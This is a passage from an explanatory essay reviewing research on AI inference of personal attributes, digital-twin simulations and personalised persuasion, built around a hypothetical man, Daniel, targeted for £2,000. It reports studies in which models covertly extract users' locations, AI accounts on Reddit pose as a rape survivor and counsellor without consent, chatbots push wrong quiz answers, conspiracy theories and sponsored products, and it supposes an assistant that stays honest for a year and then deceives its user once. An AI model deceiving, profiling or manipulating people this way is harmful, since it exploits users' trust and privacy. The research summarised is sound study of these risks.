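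The comparison covered only five broad traits, which friends and relatives judged on a ten-item form, so it doesn't show that Facebook data reveals more about people than their families know. A spouse, for example, knows many things that no personality test covers. A correlation of 0.56 also leaves about 69% of the variation between people unexplained.

It isn't clear that language models infer personality better than earlier methods. A meta-analysis cited in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* found correlations of 0.29 to 0.40 between social media data and the Big Five personality traits. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) reported correlations of 0.38 to 0.58, but its language model interviewed people in a guided chat.

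### Facts from ordinary posts

Language models have made a much bigger difference to guessing facts. Kosinski and colleagues needed data on thousands of people with known attributes to make predictions, whereas a language model can read one stranger's posts and reason about them. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. GPT-4 worked out that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre.

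Staab and colleagues tested how well nine language models could infer eight personal attributes from 520 Reddit profiles. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 63% for income to 98% for sex, and was 86% for location. It cost about a hundredth as much as human labellers. After a commercial anonymiser removed every explicit mention of a place, GPT-4 still guessed location correctly about 55% of the time, because slang and local habits remained in the text.

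However, the researchers scored the models only on attributes that a human labeller had already inferred with reasonable certainty. There were 1,066 of these, or about two of the eight for each profile, even though the researchers had chosen forums where people tend to reveal such things. So the 85.5% shows that GPT-4 could find most of what a careful human reader would find, not how likely it is to learn a random person's income.

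An AI can infer dozens of attributes about a person from a long posting history. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) used four cooperating AI agents to profile 250 Reddit users, who had written an average of 857 posts and comments each. The agents produced about 86 attributes per user, including health conditions and relationships. They inferred one user's height from his worry about fitting into a small sports car. The researchers checked 1,000 of the inferences and agreed with every one that the system had rated as high-confidence, but they did not confirm them with the users.

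On standard tests, AI's accuracy at guessing personal details has changed little since 2023. *GraphProfiler* (2026) reached 86.7% on a set of synthetic profiles and 84.6% on another dataset. Its main advance is tracing each guess to particular posts, which could help people delete the few that expose them.

AI can also connect records that people have kept apart. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) describes an agent with internet access that identified pseudonymous users of the forum Hacker News with high precision, doing work that would take a human investigator hours. In Tegmark's story, Prometheus identified Steve partly by his spelling mistakes, and this part of the plot evidently doesn't require a superintelligence. If Daniel had asked about his debt on a forum under a false name, an AI might connect the post to him.

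His assistant would hardly need such detective work, because it already has his messages. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) points out that a system can also infer more about a person over repeated conversations. A chatbot can steer the conversation too. Staab and colleagues secretly instructed one to find out users' home location, age and sex, and it guessed correctly 59% of the time. The users were simulated and had been instructed not to reveal these facts.

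For blackmail or impersonation, facts like these can be enough, with no need to predict Daniel's opinions.

### How researchers build and score a simulated person

Researchers can simulate a person by putting the person's interview transcript, survey answers or posts into a language model's prompt and telling the model to answer as that person would. To test the simulation, they ask the model other questions that the person has answered, without including those answers in the prompt, and count how often the model's answers match the person's.

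For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewed 1,052 American adults by voice for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a widely used survey of American attitudes, and played economic games for real money, then repeated both two weeks later. In the latest version of the study, from November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 simulated each participant. The table shows how often various methods gave exactly the same survey answer as the participant.

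| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, with a smaller model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

People don't always agree with themselves, so no simulation could be expected to score 100%. An earlier version of the study reported a score of 85%, which, as *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains, was the simulation's accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency. On that measure, Opus 5.5 with the interview and survey scores 72.8 / 79.5, or 92%. But giving everyone the most common answer, which requires no knowledge of anybody, scores 75%. It is more informative to ask how much of the gap between demographic guesswork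 and people's own consistency the personal data closes:

(72.8 − 60.4) / (79.5 − 60.4) ≈ 65%.

This is a strong result for questions about politics, religion and family, but it did not extend to the games, in which people decide, for example, how much money to share with a stranger. In the games, simulations given interviews and surveys had an average error of 0.29, no better than the 0.27 of simulations given only demographic facts. Participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. For someone who wants £2,000 from Daniel, predicting what he does with money is more useful than predicting his views on religion.

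### Digital twins on unfamiliar questions

Simulated people have done much worse on new kinds of question. A public dataset called Twin-2K-500 contains the answers of about 2,000 Americans to more than 500 questions on personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other subjects. Early results from simulations of these people, known as digital twins, were good. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the twins were 71.7% accurate, which is about 88% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers, but that they reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects tested.

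Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. They compared each person's answers with their digital twin's.

| What the simulation used | Accuracy | Correlation with the real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no language model | 62.9% | 0.00 |
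| Language model with no personal data | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |

The study measures accuracy by how close a twin's answer is to the person's. A twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answers 5 scores 83%, which is why random answers score so well. The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did the same. It was 0.20, about as strong as the correlation between height and intelligence. Compared with using only 14 demographic facts, adding hundreds of answers raised the correlation a little but did not detectably improve accuracy.

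The twins' answers varied less than people's did in 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to those of a model with no personal data than to those of the people they imitated. The twins were also too rational. In a newly designed test, they did not show the default effect, which is people's tendency to stick with whatever option is already selected. They did show it strongly in a classic test, probably because the model's training data described such experiments. An AI that tested a new trick on a twin might therefore wrongly conclude that the trick wouldn't work on the person.

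Several things could explain why Park and colleagues got better results. Their interviews covered some of the same areas of life as the survey, although they removed questions that overlapped closely. They also used a newer model, but when Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, neither did better overall than the older GPT-4.1. The selection of data may matter more. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), a small model answered more accurately when it received only the evidence relevant to a question instead of a person's full survey record, with the share of exact matches rising from 57% to 62%.

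All these simulations rely on people who described themselves to researchers, which Daniel has never done. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) notes that published work lacked twins built from records companies already hold, such as loyalty programme data.

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models could use people's Facebook posts to fill in a personality questionnaire as each person would. This is the closest test to an ordinary digital footprint. The models' answers were not consistently better with the posts than without them, and adding more text didn't reliably help. The models did worst with people at the extremes of personality, who may be the most interesting to a manipulator. The models were old, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, so a current one might learn more from the same posts.

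### Predicting which argument will work

A few studies have tried to predict persuasion itself. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, used the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes their mind. They tried to predict whether a given reply would change a particular user's mind, based on that user's earlier posts and comments, an average of 784 per user. One model wrote a question about the user that seemed relevant to the dispute, such as whether they valued personal freedom over collective benefit. A search tool found the posts most relevant to that question, another model summarised them in a profile, and a final model made the prediction.

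The headline result was a rise in Llama 3.3 70B's F1 score from 33% to 47%. F1 combines the share of successful replies that the model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right, so it can rise just because the model uses a better cutoff for predicting success. A more informative measure is how often the model ranks a successful reply above an unsuccessful one. Llama did this 65% of the time without any personal history and 68% with the profile. With GPT-4o mini, the profile slightly lowered this figure.

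Most of what the model could predict came from the argument and the original post, and the person's history added little. If successful and unsuccessful replies were equally common, the two figures would correspond to correlations of very roughly 0.27 and 0.32. In the earlier example of an AI that rehearses a thousand messages, the personal history would then add about half a point on a 100-point scale.

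The three models tested also showed almost no agreement on which of a user's old posts were useful. There would probably have been more agreement if those posts had revealed something stable about what persuades that user. But these models were fairly weak by the standards of late 2026, and stronger ones might find more in the same posts.

*Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) simulated users of the same forum. It replaced each user's last reply in a real debate with one from a simulated user based on that person's profile. A second model then scored the new ending. The scores separated debates that had changed the real user's mind from those that hadn't in 67% of cases, compared with 61% when the simulation had no profile. Persuaders who could read the profiles did 18% better against such simulated users, but that result is partly circular because the simulated users were following the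 same profiles.

### Following a belief through a conversation

To rehearse a whole conversation, an AI would have to predict how someone's belief changes after each message. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 argue with people and asked them to rate their belief again after every message. The researchers divided 84 of these people into two groups by how their ratings changed over the conversation. One group of 44 people had moved about 4 points out of 100, while the other 40 people had moved about 44 points, shifting early and then drifting part of the way back. This suggests that the average effect of a conversation describes few of the people in it, though it doesn't prove that there are two types of person, because a method that sorts people into two groups will always find two.

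Ordinary language models simulated these people poorly. The researchers compared GPT-5's arguments with a persuader that only repeated one sentence, saying that the proposition was true or false. On average, the repeated sentence changed the simulated people's beliefs more than GPT-5's arguments did. In one example, about whether governments should be able to censor the internet, GPT-5's arguments left the simulated person's belief almost unchanged, while the repeated sentence moved it by 89 points. An AI that practiced persuasion on such a simulation would learn to repeat itself, and would probably fail to persuade a human.

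Moore and colleagues then built a more structured simulation. It stores probabilities for the disputed claim and a few related beliefs. When a message arrives, a language model splits it into separate arguments, a formula adjusts the beliefs each argument bears on, and the language model writes a reply that fits the new beliefs. The simulated person's beliefs changed less in response to the repeated sentence than to GPT-5. An AI judge scored its behaviour 81 out of 100 for how humanlike it was, compared with 80 for real participants and 65 for an ordinary language model.

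It is much easier for a simulation to seem human than to behave like Daniel, though. When the researchers tried to reproduce the belief changes of particular people, the structured simulation was off by an average of 14.3 points and an ordinary language model by 14.5, which they call a pilot result. These errors are about as large as the 13.9-point effect of an entire AI conversation in the contest with expert persuaders. The simulation started from people's stated beliefs on one subject and had no file on any of them, so the test doesn't show what a year of someone's messages would add.

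Daniel's assistant might have better data than any of these researchers, because it has seen what he did after hundreds of suggestions. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* cites work in which training on people's observed behaviour improved predictions of their later actions. But none of these studies tested the full rehearsal. To test it, researchers would have to build a simulation from one person's records, try many messages on it, and then send the real person either the message that did best or one picked at random.

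## Whether personal data makes an AI more persuasive

To test whether personal data makes an AI more persuasive, researchers give one AI facts about the people it is trying to persuade, withhold them from an otherwise identical AI, and compare how far each shifts people's views. In most of these experiments, the data has added little or nothing. A few studies have seemed to show large gains, but the best known got its headline figure by comparing an AI that had personal data with a human who had none.

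### GPT-4 against human debaters

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans hold ten-minute written debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The researchers randomly chose the topic, the side each person had to argue, and whether the opponent was GPT-4 or another participant. In half of the debates, the opponent received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. People rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

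The main result was that people who debated GPT-4 when it had their personal data had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent than people who debated a human who did not have it. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the chance itself rises by less than 81%. For example, if 30% of people would otherwise have ended up above some level of agreement, raising the odds from 0.43 to 0.78 increases that share to 44%.

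The study also reported that GPT-4 with data was the more persuasive of the two 64.4% of the time, leaving out ties. This is the same result in another form. Two equally good debaters would each win half of the contests, which is odds of 1 to 1. Raising those odds by 81.2% makes them 1.812 to 1, so GPT-4 wins

1.812 / (1.812 + 1) = 1.812 / 2.812 ≈ 64.4%.

Neither figure is the share of people who changed their minds. The figures also don't isolate the effect of the data, because the AI opponent had the six facts and the human opponent did not. The same conversion gives win rates for the other comparisons.

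| Comparison | Change in odds | 95% interval | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with data against a human without | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | 64.4% |
| GPT-4 without data against a human without | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 54.9% |
| Human with data against a human without | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4 with data against GPT-4 without | +48.7% | −2.9% to +127.6% | 59.8% |

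Only the last row shows how the data affected GPT-4's persuasiveness. The original article reported a statistically significant difference, with a p-value of 0.04, meaning a 4% probability of a difference at least this large if the data had no effect. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, changed the p-value to 0.07 after finding a calculation error, and now say the comparison can't establish that personalisation made GPT-4 more persuasive. Their best estimate is still a considerable gain, but each version of GPT-4 took part in only 150 debates, so the true effect could be anything from a slight loss to more than doubled odds.

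GPT-4 was also limited to one or two sentences at each stage, so it couldn't present many facts, as newer models do. With so little room, a debater has to choose its argument carefully, and facts about the listener may help most with that choice. Salvi and colleagues found no difference in writing style between the two versions of GPT-4, and suspect that the version with personal data raised different issues. Human debaters given the same facts were not detectably more persuasive, though they had only a few minutes to read a profile and write.

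### Messages matched to personality

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports four studies with 1,788 people, in which GPT-3 and ChatGPT wrote advertisements and political appeals tailored to psychological traits. For example, one iPhone ad was for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet". Extraverts tended to prefer the ad written for extraverts, and people open to new experiences preferred the one written for them, but matching on agreeableness had no detectable effect. The preferences largely persisted when the researchers told people that an AI had tailored the ads to personality.

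However, most participants only rated how persuasive a message seemed, and people can rate an ad highly without buying the product. In one study, people who were one standard deviation more extraverted said they would pay $33 more for the phone in the ad written for extraverts. In a stricter test, where 320 people each saw only one version of a message, matching still raised ratings but had no detectable effect on how much people said they would spend or donate. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* also relied on ratings. Its 1,244 participants rated real British political ads from Facebook as more persuasive when the text suited their own level of openness.

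Most of these tests compared the matched message with one written for a different type of person. An introvert may prefer the quiet ad only because the other one is irritating, in which case a generic ad might have worked just as well.

The participants had also described their own personalities in a questionnaire, whereas a manipulator would usually have to infer Daniel's. Perla, Maran and colleagues (2026), in *The (In)effectiveness of psychological targeting*, pooled 41 studies of the two steps involved, which are inferring personality from a digital footprint and tailoring messages to it. They estimate that footprints predict about 5% of the variation in personality. That is a correlation of √0.05 ≈ 0.22, far below the 0.56 that an earlier study reported for Facebook Likes. With a guess this poor, most of the benefit disappears. If one standard deviation of real extraversion is worth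 $33, one standard deviation of inferred extraversion is worth only about

$33 × 0.22 ≈ $7.

Perla and colleagues also found that tailored messages had negligible effects on behaviour. After allowing for flaws in the studies, they conclude that the effect of the whole process approaches zero.

### Large tests on political questions

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, directly compared personalised messages with generic ones. They asked 8,587 Americans for ten facts about themselves, including age, occupation, religion, location and party. GPT-4 then wrote most of them an argument of about 200 words on one of four issues. The argument was generic, tailored to between one and nine of the reader's own attributes, or tailored to false attributes. GPT-4 was told to hide that it knew anything about the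 reader. The effects below are percentage-point differences from people who read nothing.

| Issue | Generic | Tailored to true attributes | Tailored to false attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Average, weighted by precision | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

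In the experiment, the average difference between generic and correctly tailored messages could be due to chance, and the reported p-value implies that the true gain from tailoring is unlikely to exceed about 1 point. Messages based on nine attributes did no better than messages based on one.

In the NATO results, the generic message was more persuasive than the messages based on either true or false personal attributes. If Hackenburg and Margetts had compared only true with false attributes, they might have wrongly concluded that accurate personal data makes a message almost six times as persuasive.

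They suggest that the best arguments for a policy may appeal to nearly everyone, or that GPT-4 may have relied on false or stereotyped assumptions about what, say, a religious Democrat believes. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) accept that their result doesn't rule out AI benefiting from personal data, and think later models or other methods may do better.

The *Levers* experiments provide a more precise estimate, and they did find a gain. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods of personalisation. The simplest put a person's starting attitude, and their own explanation of it, into the AI's prompt. The second trained the persuading model on conversations that came with this information and nine demographic and political facts. The third used the same data to choose the most promising of several draft replies for each person. No method added more than 1 point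 in any experiment. The average gain from personalisation was 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and telling the AI to supply facts added about five times that.

A gain this small is consistent with the debate experiment. If people's final ratings vary by about 30 points, a gain of 0.43 points corresponds to roughly 3% higher odds, well inside the interval that Salvi and colleagues now report.

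*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) similarly found, in two studies of controversial American issues, that neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But in *Levers*, conversation was much more persuasive than a static message, so the models or methods that Argyle and colleagues used may not have been able to detect moderate differences. This possibility makes their result on customisation weaker evidence.

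Researchers can also credit personalisation with persuasion that something else caused. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes three political experiments by Lin and colleagues in which every participant talked to a personalised chatbot. A later analysis of the conversations identified personalisation as the most effective strategy. But when the researchers ran a fourth experiment and gave some participants an unpersonalised chatbot, they found no significant difference.

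### The secret experiment on Reddit

From late 2024 to early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested personalised AI on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. They used AI-run accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. One version of the AI received only the post it was answering. Another also received a language model's guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on their posting history. A third was trained to imitate comments that had succeeded on the forum.

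According to a draft that the researchers shared, about 18% of the personalised comments changed the poster's mind, compared with 17% of the generic ones, 9% of the imitations and roughly 3% of comments by ordinary users. The difference between the personalised and generic comments is the more relevant one for judging the value of personal data, and it is far too small to distinguish from chance. News reports concentrated on the sixfold gap between AI and humans.

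The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025 and made a formal complaint. Nobody had consented to take part, and the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. Under different accounts, the AI had posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor, and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Critics objected both to the false identities and to the profiling of people who had come to the forum for honest discussion. Reddit threatened legal action, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the researchers decided not to publish.

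Ethical objections aside, these figures are weak evidence. The draft never became a full paper that others could check. Ordinary users choose which posts to answer and often write only a line, so they are not a fair comparison for an AI that wrote a full argument every time. An account that claims to have lived through something may persuade people because of that claim, whether or not its replies use personal data such as their age. Nobody asked the posters whether the guesses about them were right, so the personalised replies may often have been tailored to wrong information.

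### Donations, expert advice and real advertisements

Three studies from 2026 tested personalisation outside political debate. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments with about 650 Americans each. Everyone saw six short social media posts for cancer charities and could divide a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Some posts were generic, some suited the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, and some suited a person with different characteristics. Humans wrote half of the posts and GPT-4.5 wrote the other half.

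In the first experiment, personalised posts raised no more money than generic ones. In the second, readers gave an average of 13.7% of their 10-cent bonus in response to a personalised post and 11.1% in response to a generic one, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. Six charities were competing for the same bonus, so some of this gain may have come from other charities rather than from the reader's own share.

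The gain was also an average over human and AI writers, and the human writers in the second experiment were addressing people like themselves. Readers in that experiment rated GPT-4.5's personalised posts 4.93 out of 7 for persuasiveness and its generic posts 4.94. When GPT-4.5 had tailored a post to a different kind of person from the reader, the rating fell to 4.55. The same mismatch did not significantly lower the ratings of posts by human writers, perhaps because GPT-4.5 followed the tailoring instruction more thoroughly than they did.

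Yazan and colleagues studied advice on a subject that people knew nothing about. They asked 407 people in Britain whether a fictional city should approve a budget that experts had recommended to cover the risks of a flood barrier. An assistant built on GPT-5.4 then argued against the experts, using the same counterarguments for everyone. One version presented them neutrally. Others explained them with analogies from the person's job or hobbies, added praise and emojis, or did both.

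The plain version reduced confidence in the experts the most. Adding only personal analogies or only warmth made the reduction about 7 points smaller on a 100-point scale, while the version with both reduced confidence about as much as the plain one. People's decisions did not detectably differ between versions. With each version, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget later rejected it.

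This assistant told people it was tailoring its answer to their background, and its analogies added about 21 words but no new information about the budget. A manipulator would have more reason to hide what it knew and use it to choose the argument. The experiment is therefore better evidence about openly personal framing than about how a hostile AI would use Daniel's file. It also shows that an AI can turn many people against expert advice without knowing anything about them.

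*How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* (El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues) reports a field test on Meta's platforms in which a newspaper article was advertised to people in Britain. Language models adapted the ad's text to women, men, young adults or people over 55. None of the three ways of adapting it significantly raised the share of people who engaged with the ad, for example by liking or sharing it. Among people over 55, a smaller share engaged with the ad when its tone and language were adapted (14%) than with the generic one (19%). Meta's software decides which users see each ad, so this was not a true randomised experiment.

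Tailoring had a clearer effect on that software. When El Fraihi and colleagues specified no audience, language aimed at women reduced men's share of the people reached from 63% to 54%. Two kinds of text aimed at older people backfired, cutting older people's share from 14% to 8%. These shifts would matter a good deal to an advertiser but not to someone who only wants to reach Daniel.

### Why the results differ

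Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers compared. An AI with personal data may beat a human because it is an AI, and a well-matched message may beat a badly matched one because the bad match is off-putting. Neither comparison shows that personal data makes a message more persuasive than a good generic one. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), for instance, AI-written ads tailored to personality roughly tied with human-written ones (51.1% of preferences to 48.9%). Because this study compared AI with human writers, it doesn't show whether tailoring works. In the paper's second study, AI-written ads that used general appeals, such as authority or a product's popularity, won 59.1% of preferences.

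An AI can also collect personal data during a conversation. In *Levers*, the AI without a file could ask people why they held their view and adapt to the answer, so the AI with a written explanation in its prompt had only a head start. An AI that can send only one message and gets no reply has more to gain from a file, if the file contains something useful.

Demographic facts usually don't contain much that is useful. As Yazan and colleagues summarise their argument, Teeny and Matz hold that tailoring to a characteristic shouldn't work on people who attach no importance to it. Even when people do care, such facts are a weak guide to which argument will suit them. Suppose an AI can use either of two arguments, and the one that suits the listener moves them 4 points further. If knowing the listener's party raises the chance of choosing correctly from 50% to 55%, the gain is

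(0.55 − 0.50) × 4 = 0.2 points.

Knowing the listener well enough to pick the argument they prefer 90% of the time would add 1.6 points, eight times as much. But an AI with room for 300 words can make both arguments, so it hardly needs to know which one the listener prefers. This may be why models that persuade with large numbers of facts gain so little from personalisation, while GPT-4, restricted to two sentences, perhaps gained more.

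Models may also make poor use of a more detailed profile. When Matz and colleagues tried giving ChatGPT a fuller description of someone's personality, it addressed the traits one by one instead of combining them into a picture of one person, so they gave it only the person's most distinctive trait. Current models write much better and may have overcome this.

A wrong guess about a person can reduce an AI's persuasiveness more than a right one increases it. If a right guess adds 1 point and a wrong one subtracts 3, a guess has to be right more than 75% of the time to be worth using. GPT-4 inferred location from Reddit profiles with 86% accuracy and income with 63%, so under these invented numbers an AI with the same accuracy should mention the person's city but not their salary. This is much less of a problem for Daniel's assistant, which can read his bank statements.

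### Intimate data and high stakes

Most of these experiments gave an AI a few facts about a stranger and asked it to change that person's opinion on public policy or sell them something. None gave it months of someone's private messages and had it try to make that person give up something valuable. We therefore can't assume that the small gains would carry over to an attempt on Daniel.

One reason is that his file bears directly on what the manipulator wants. A call about his loan is about his debts, which wouldn't help anyone argue about NATO. An AI that knew neither the lender nor the sum could hardly make him a believable offer. Knowing about the letter that frightened him would also make the caller seem genuine, and he might then stop questioning whether the offer made sense. In the experiments, by contrast, personal facts only changed how the AI argued its case.

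Timing could also matter. Older research on human-written messages found that matching a message to someone's situation usually works better than matching it to a stable trait. A record of Daniel's messages would show when he was frightened, short of sleep or on bad terms with his wife. The experiments on AI didn't test the effect of timing, because participants chose when to take part and the AI couldn't wait until they were vulnerable.

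Some evidence also suggests that richer data may not make an AI much more persuasive. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, users grew no more attached to an AI that remembered earlier chats than to one that didn't. On ChangeMyView, hundreds of a user's old posts barely improved predictions of which arguments would persuade them. In *Levers*, people's own explanations of their views added less than a point to persuasion, though they should be more useful than age or party.

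But these results concern attachment and argument, and someone who wants £2,000 from Daniel may not need either. A year of his messages might greatly help the AI choose which lie to tell him and when, even if they did little to improve its reasoning about his loan.

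## Whether an AI can lead people against their own interests

People in persuasion experiments usually lose nothing by agreeing with the AI, whereas Daniel would lose £2,000. For cases like his, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will do no better than trained humans at getting people to act against their own self-interest.

Researchers can't ethically do participants real harm, so they use substitutes such as wrong answers in a paid quiz, conspiracy theories, purchases, donations and harmless imitations of fraud. Each of these tests either involves little harm or doesn't compare the AI with a trained human attempting the same task.

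### Wrong answers and false beliefs

The quiz is the clearest case of people losing money by listening to an AI. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, rewarded 888 people for correct answers to ten two-option questions. Some took the quiz alone, and the others chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human persuader. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Human persuaders earned a bonus when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful.

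| Persuader | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the right answer | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (quiz taken alone) | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

When Claude argued for the wrong answer, it lowered accuracy by 15.1 percentage points, about twice as much as the human persuaders did. It led people to get wrong about one in five of the questions they would otherwise have got right, compared with about one in nine for the human persuaders. Following this advice was against the quiz takers' interests because every mistake reduced their pay. But only part of a quiz reward was at stake, and the human persuaders were ordinary online workers with no special training. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 also misled people more often than the human persuaders in the first experiment had,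 although it was no better than them at guiding people to the right answer.

On the first question of the quiz, people followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed a human, but this lead fell by about a point with each further question, to about 4 points by the tenth. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After people had stayed confident of the right answer despite Claude's arguments, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. They did not become warier of human persuaders in the same situation.

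This is good evidence for the sceptics' view that people are vigilant. But Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time, often on questions whose answers people already knew, so they had many chances to catch it. Daniel's assistant could be honest all year and then deceive him once, about something he couldn't check. When Claude argued for correct answers, Liu and colleagues found no significant decline in its influence.

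False beliefs are harder to count as a loss because they may never harm the believer. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. One participant wondered whether the government was using aircraft trails to control people's behaviour. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. An AI was randomly assigned to argue for or against each participant's theory. The table shows the average change in belief on a 0 to 100 scale.

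| AI | When it argued for the theory | When it argued against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

GPT-5.2 usually refused to promote the theory or argued against it, and it lowered belief by 14 points even when told to raise it. The other models were not consistently more persuasive when arguing for the truth unless the researchers told them to be accurate. Even then, GPT-4o raised belief by 4.6 points, apparently by selecting true facts that pointed to a false conclusion. This is a problem for Tom Stafford's reassuring argument that persuasion depends on what can reasonably be claimed.

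These conversations didn't overturn firm convictions. Participants' belief began at about 55, close to the middle of the scale, and in the first experiment only 7% moved 40 points or more towards the conspiracy theory, compared with 16% who moved that far away from it. When a second AI conversation corrected the false claims, which a manipulator would not arrange, belief fell to about 6 points below where it had started.

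People were also more cautious about what they would say in public. Claude, Gemini and Grok did not significantly increase the share of participants who would post in support of their theory, although the same models had raised private belief by 16 to 23 points. Costello and colleagues suggest that people were protecting their reputations. If so, even a small personal risk can stop people from acting on a new belief. To avoid spreading conspiracy theories, the researchers asked participants only to draft a post and say how likely they were to share it.

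Some people were much easier to persuade than others, and those who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in either direction. Frequent users of AI were more resistant, and age and political identity made no reliable difference. A manipulator might therefore learn more about Daniel's susceptibility from how he talks about his assistant than from the demographic facts that most personalisation experiments have used. No human tried to promote the same conspiracy theories, so the study can't show whether the AI was more persuasive than a person would have been.

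### Purchases and investments

Shopping involves people's everyday interests more directly. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American readers of ebooks to choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books it displayed as "sponsored" and promoted them in one of five ways. The chatbots ran on five models, which did about equally well.

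| How the shop promoted sponsored books | People who chose one |
|---|---|
| Search engine that listed them first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot that tried to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot that tried to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

If the neutral chatbot didn't affect people's choices, about 73% of people would have picked an unsponsored book without persuasion, and the persuasive chatbot changed nearly half of those choices. Only 22% of the people it talked to noticed any bias, and that fell to 15% when the chatbot tried to hide it. The difference between 61.2% and 55.5% could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that labels and warnings protected anyone.

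It is less clear that the chatbot made anyone worse off. Participants could exchange their book for $1, and 30% to 39% kept it, with no detectable difference between the five groups. When they learned which books the shop had promoted, about 5 percentage points fewer of those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept theirs. Salvi and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that the chatbot created real conviction. A simpler explanation is that people didn't much mind which book they got. The catalogue came from lists of readers' favourites, and most participants gave up a book worth about $7 for $1. The experiment shows that an AI can redirect a choice people hardly care about. It did not include a human bookseller for comparison.

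In the Google DeepMind study, Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments, including some on investments and health products, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the investment experiments, participants divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between a safe fund and a risky one, and Gemini 3 Pro tried to move them towards one of the two. They could then stake a real bonus of about $1 on their plan. In the health experiments, participants could give up some of their bonus for a trial of a fictional food supplement.

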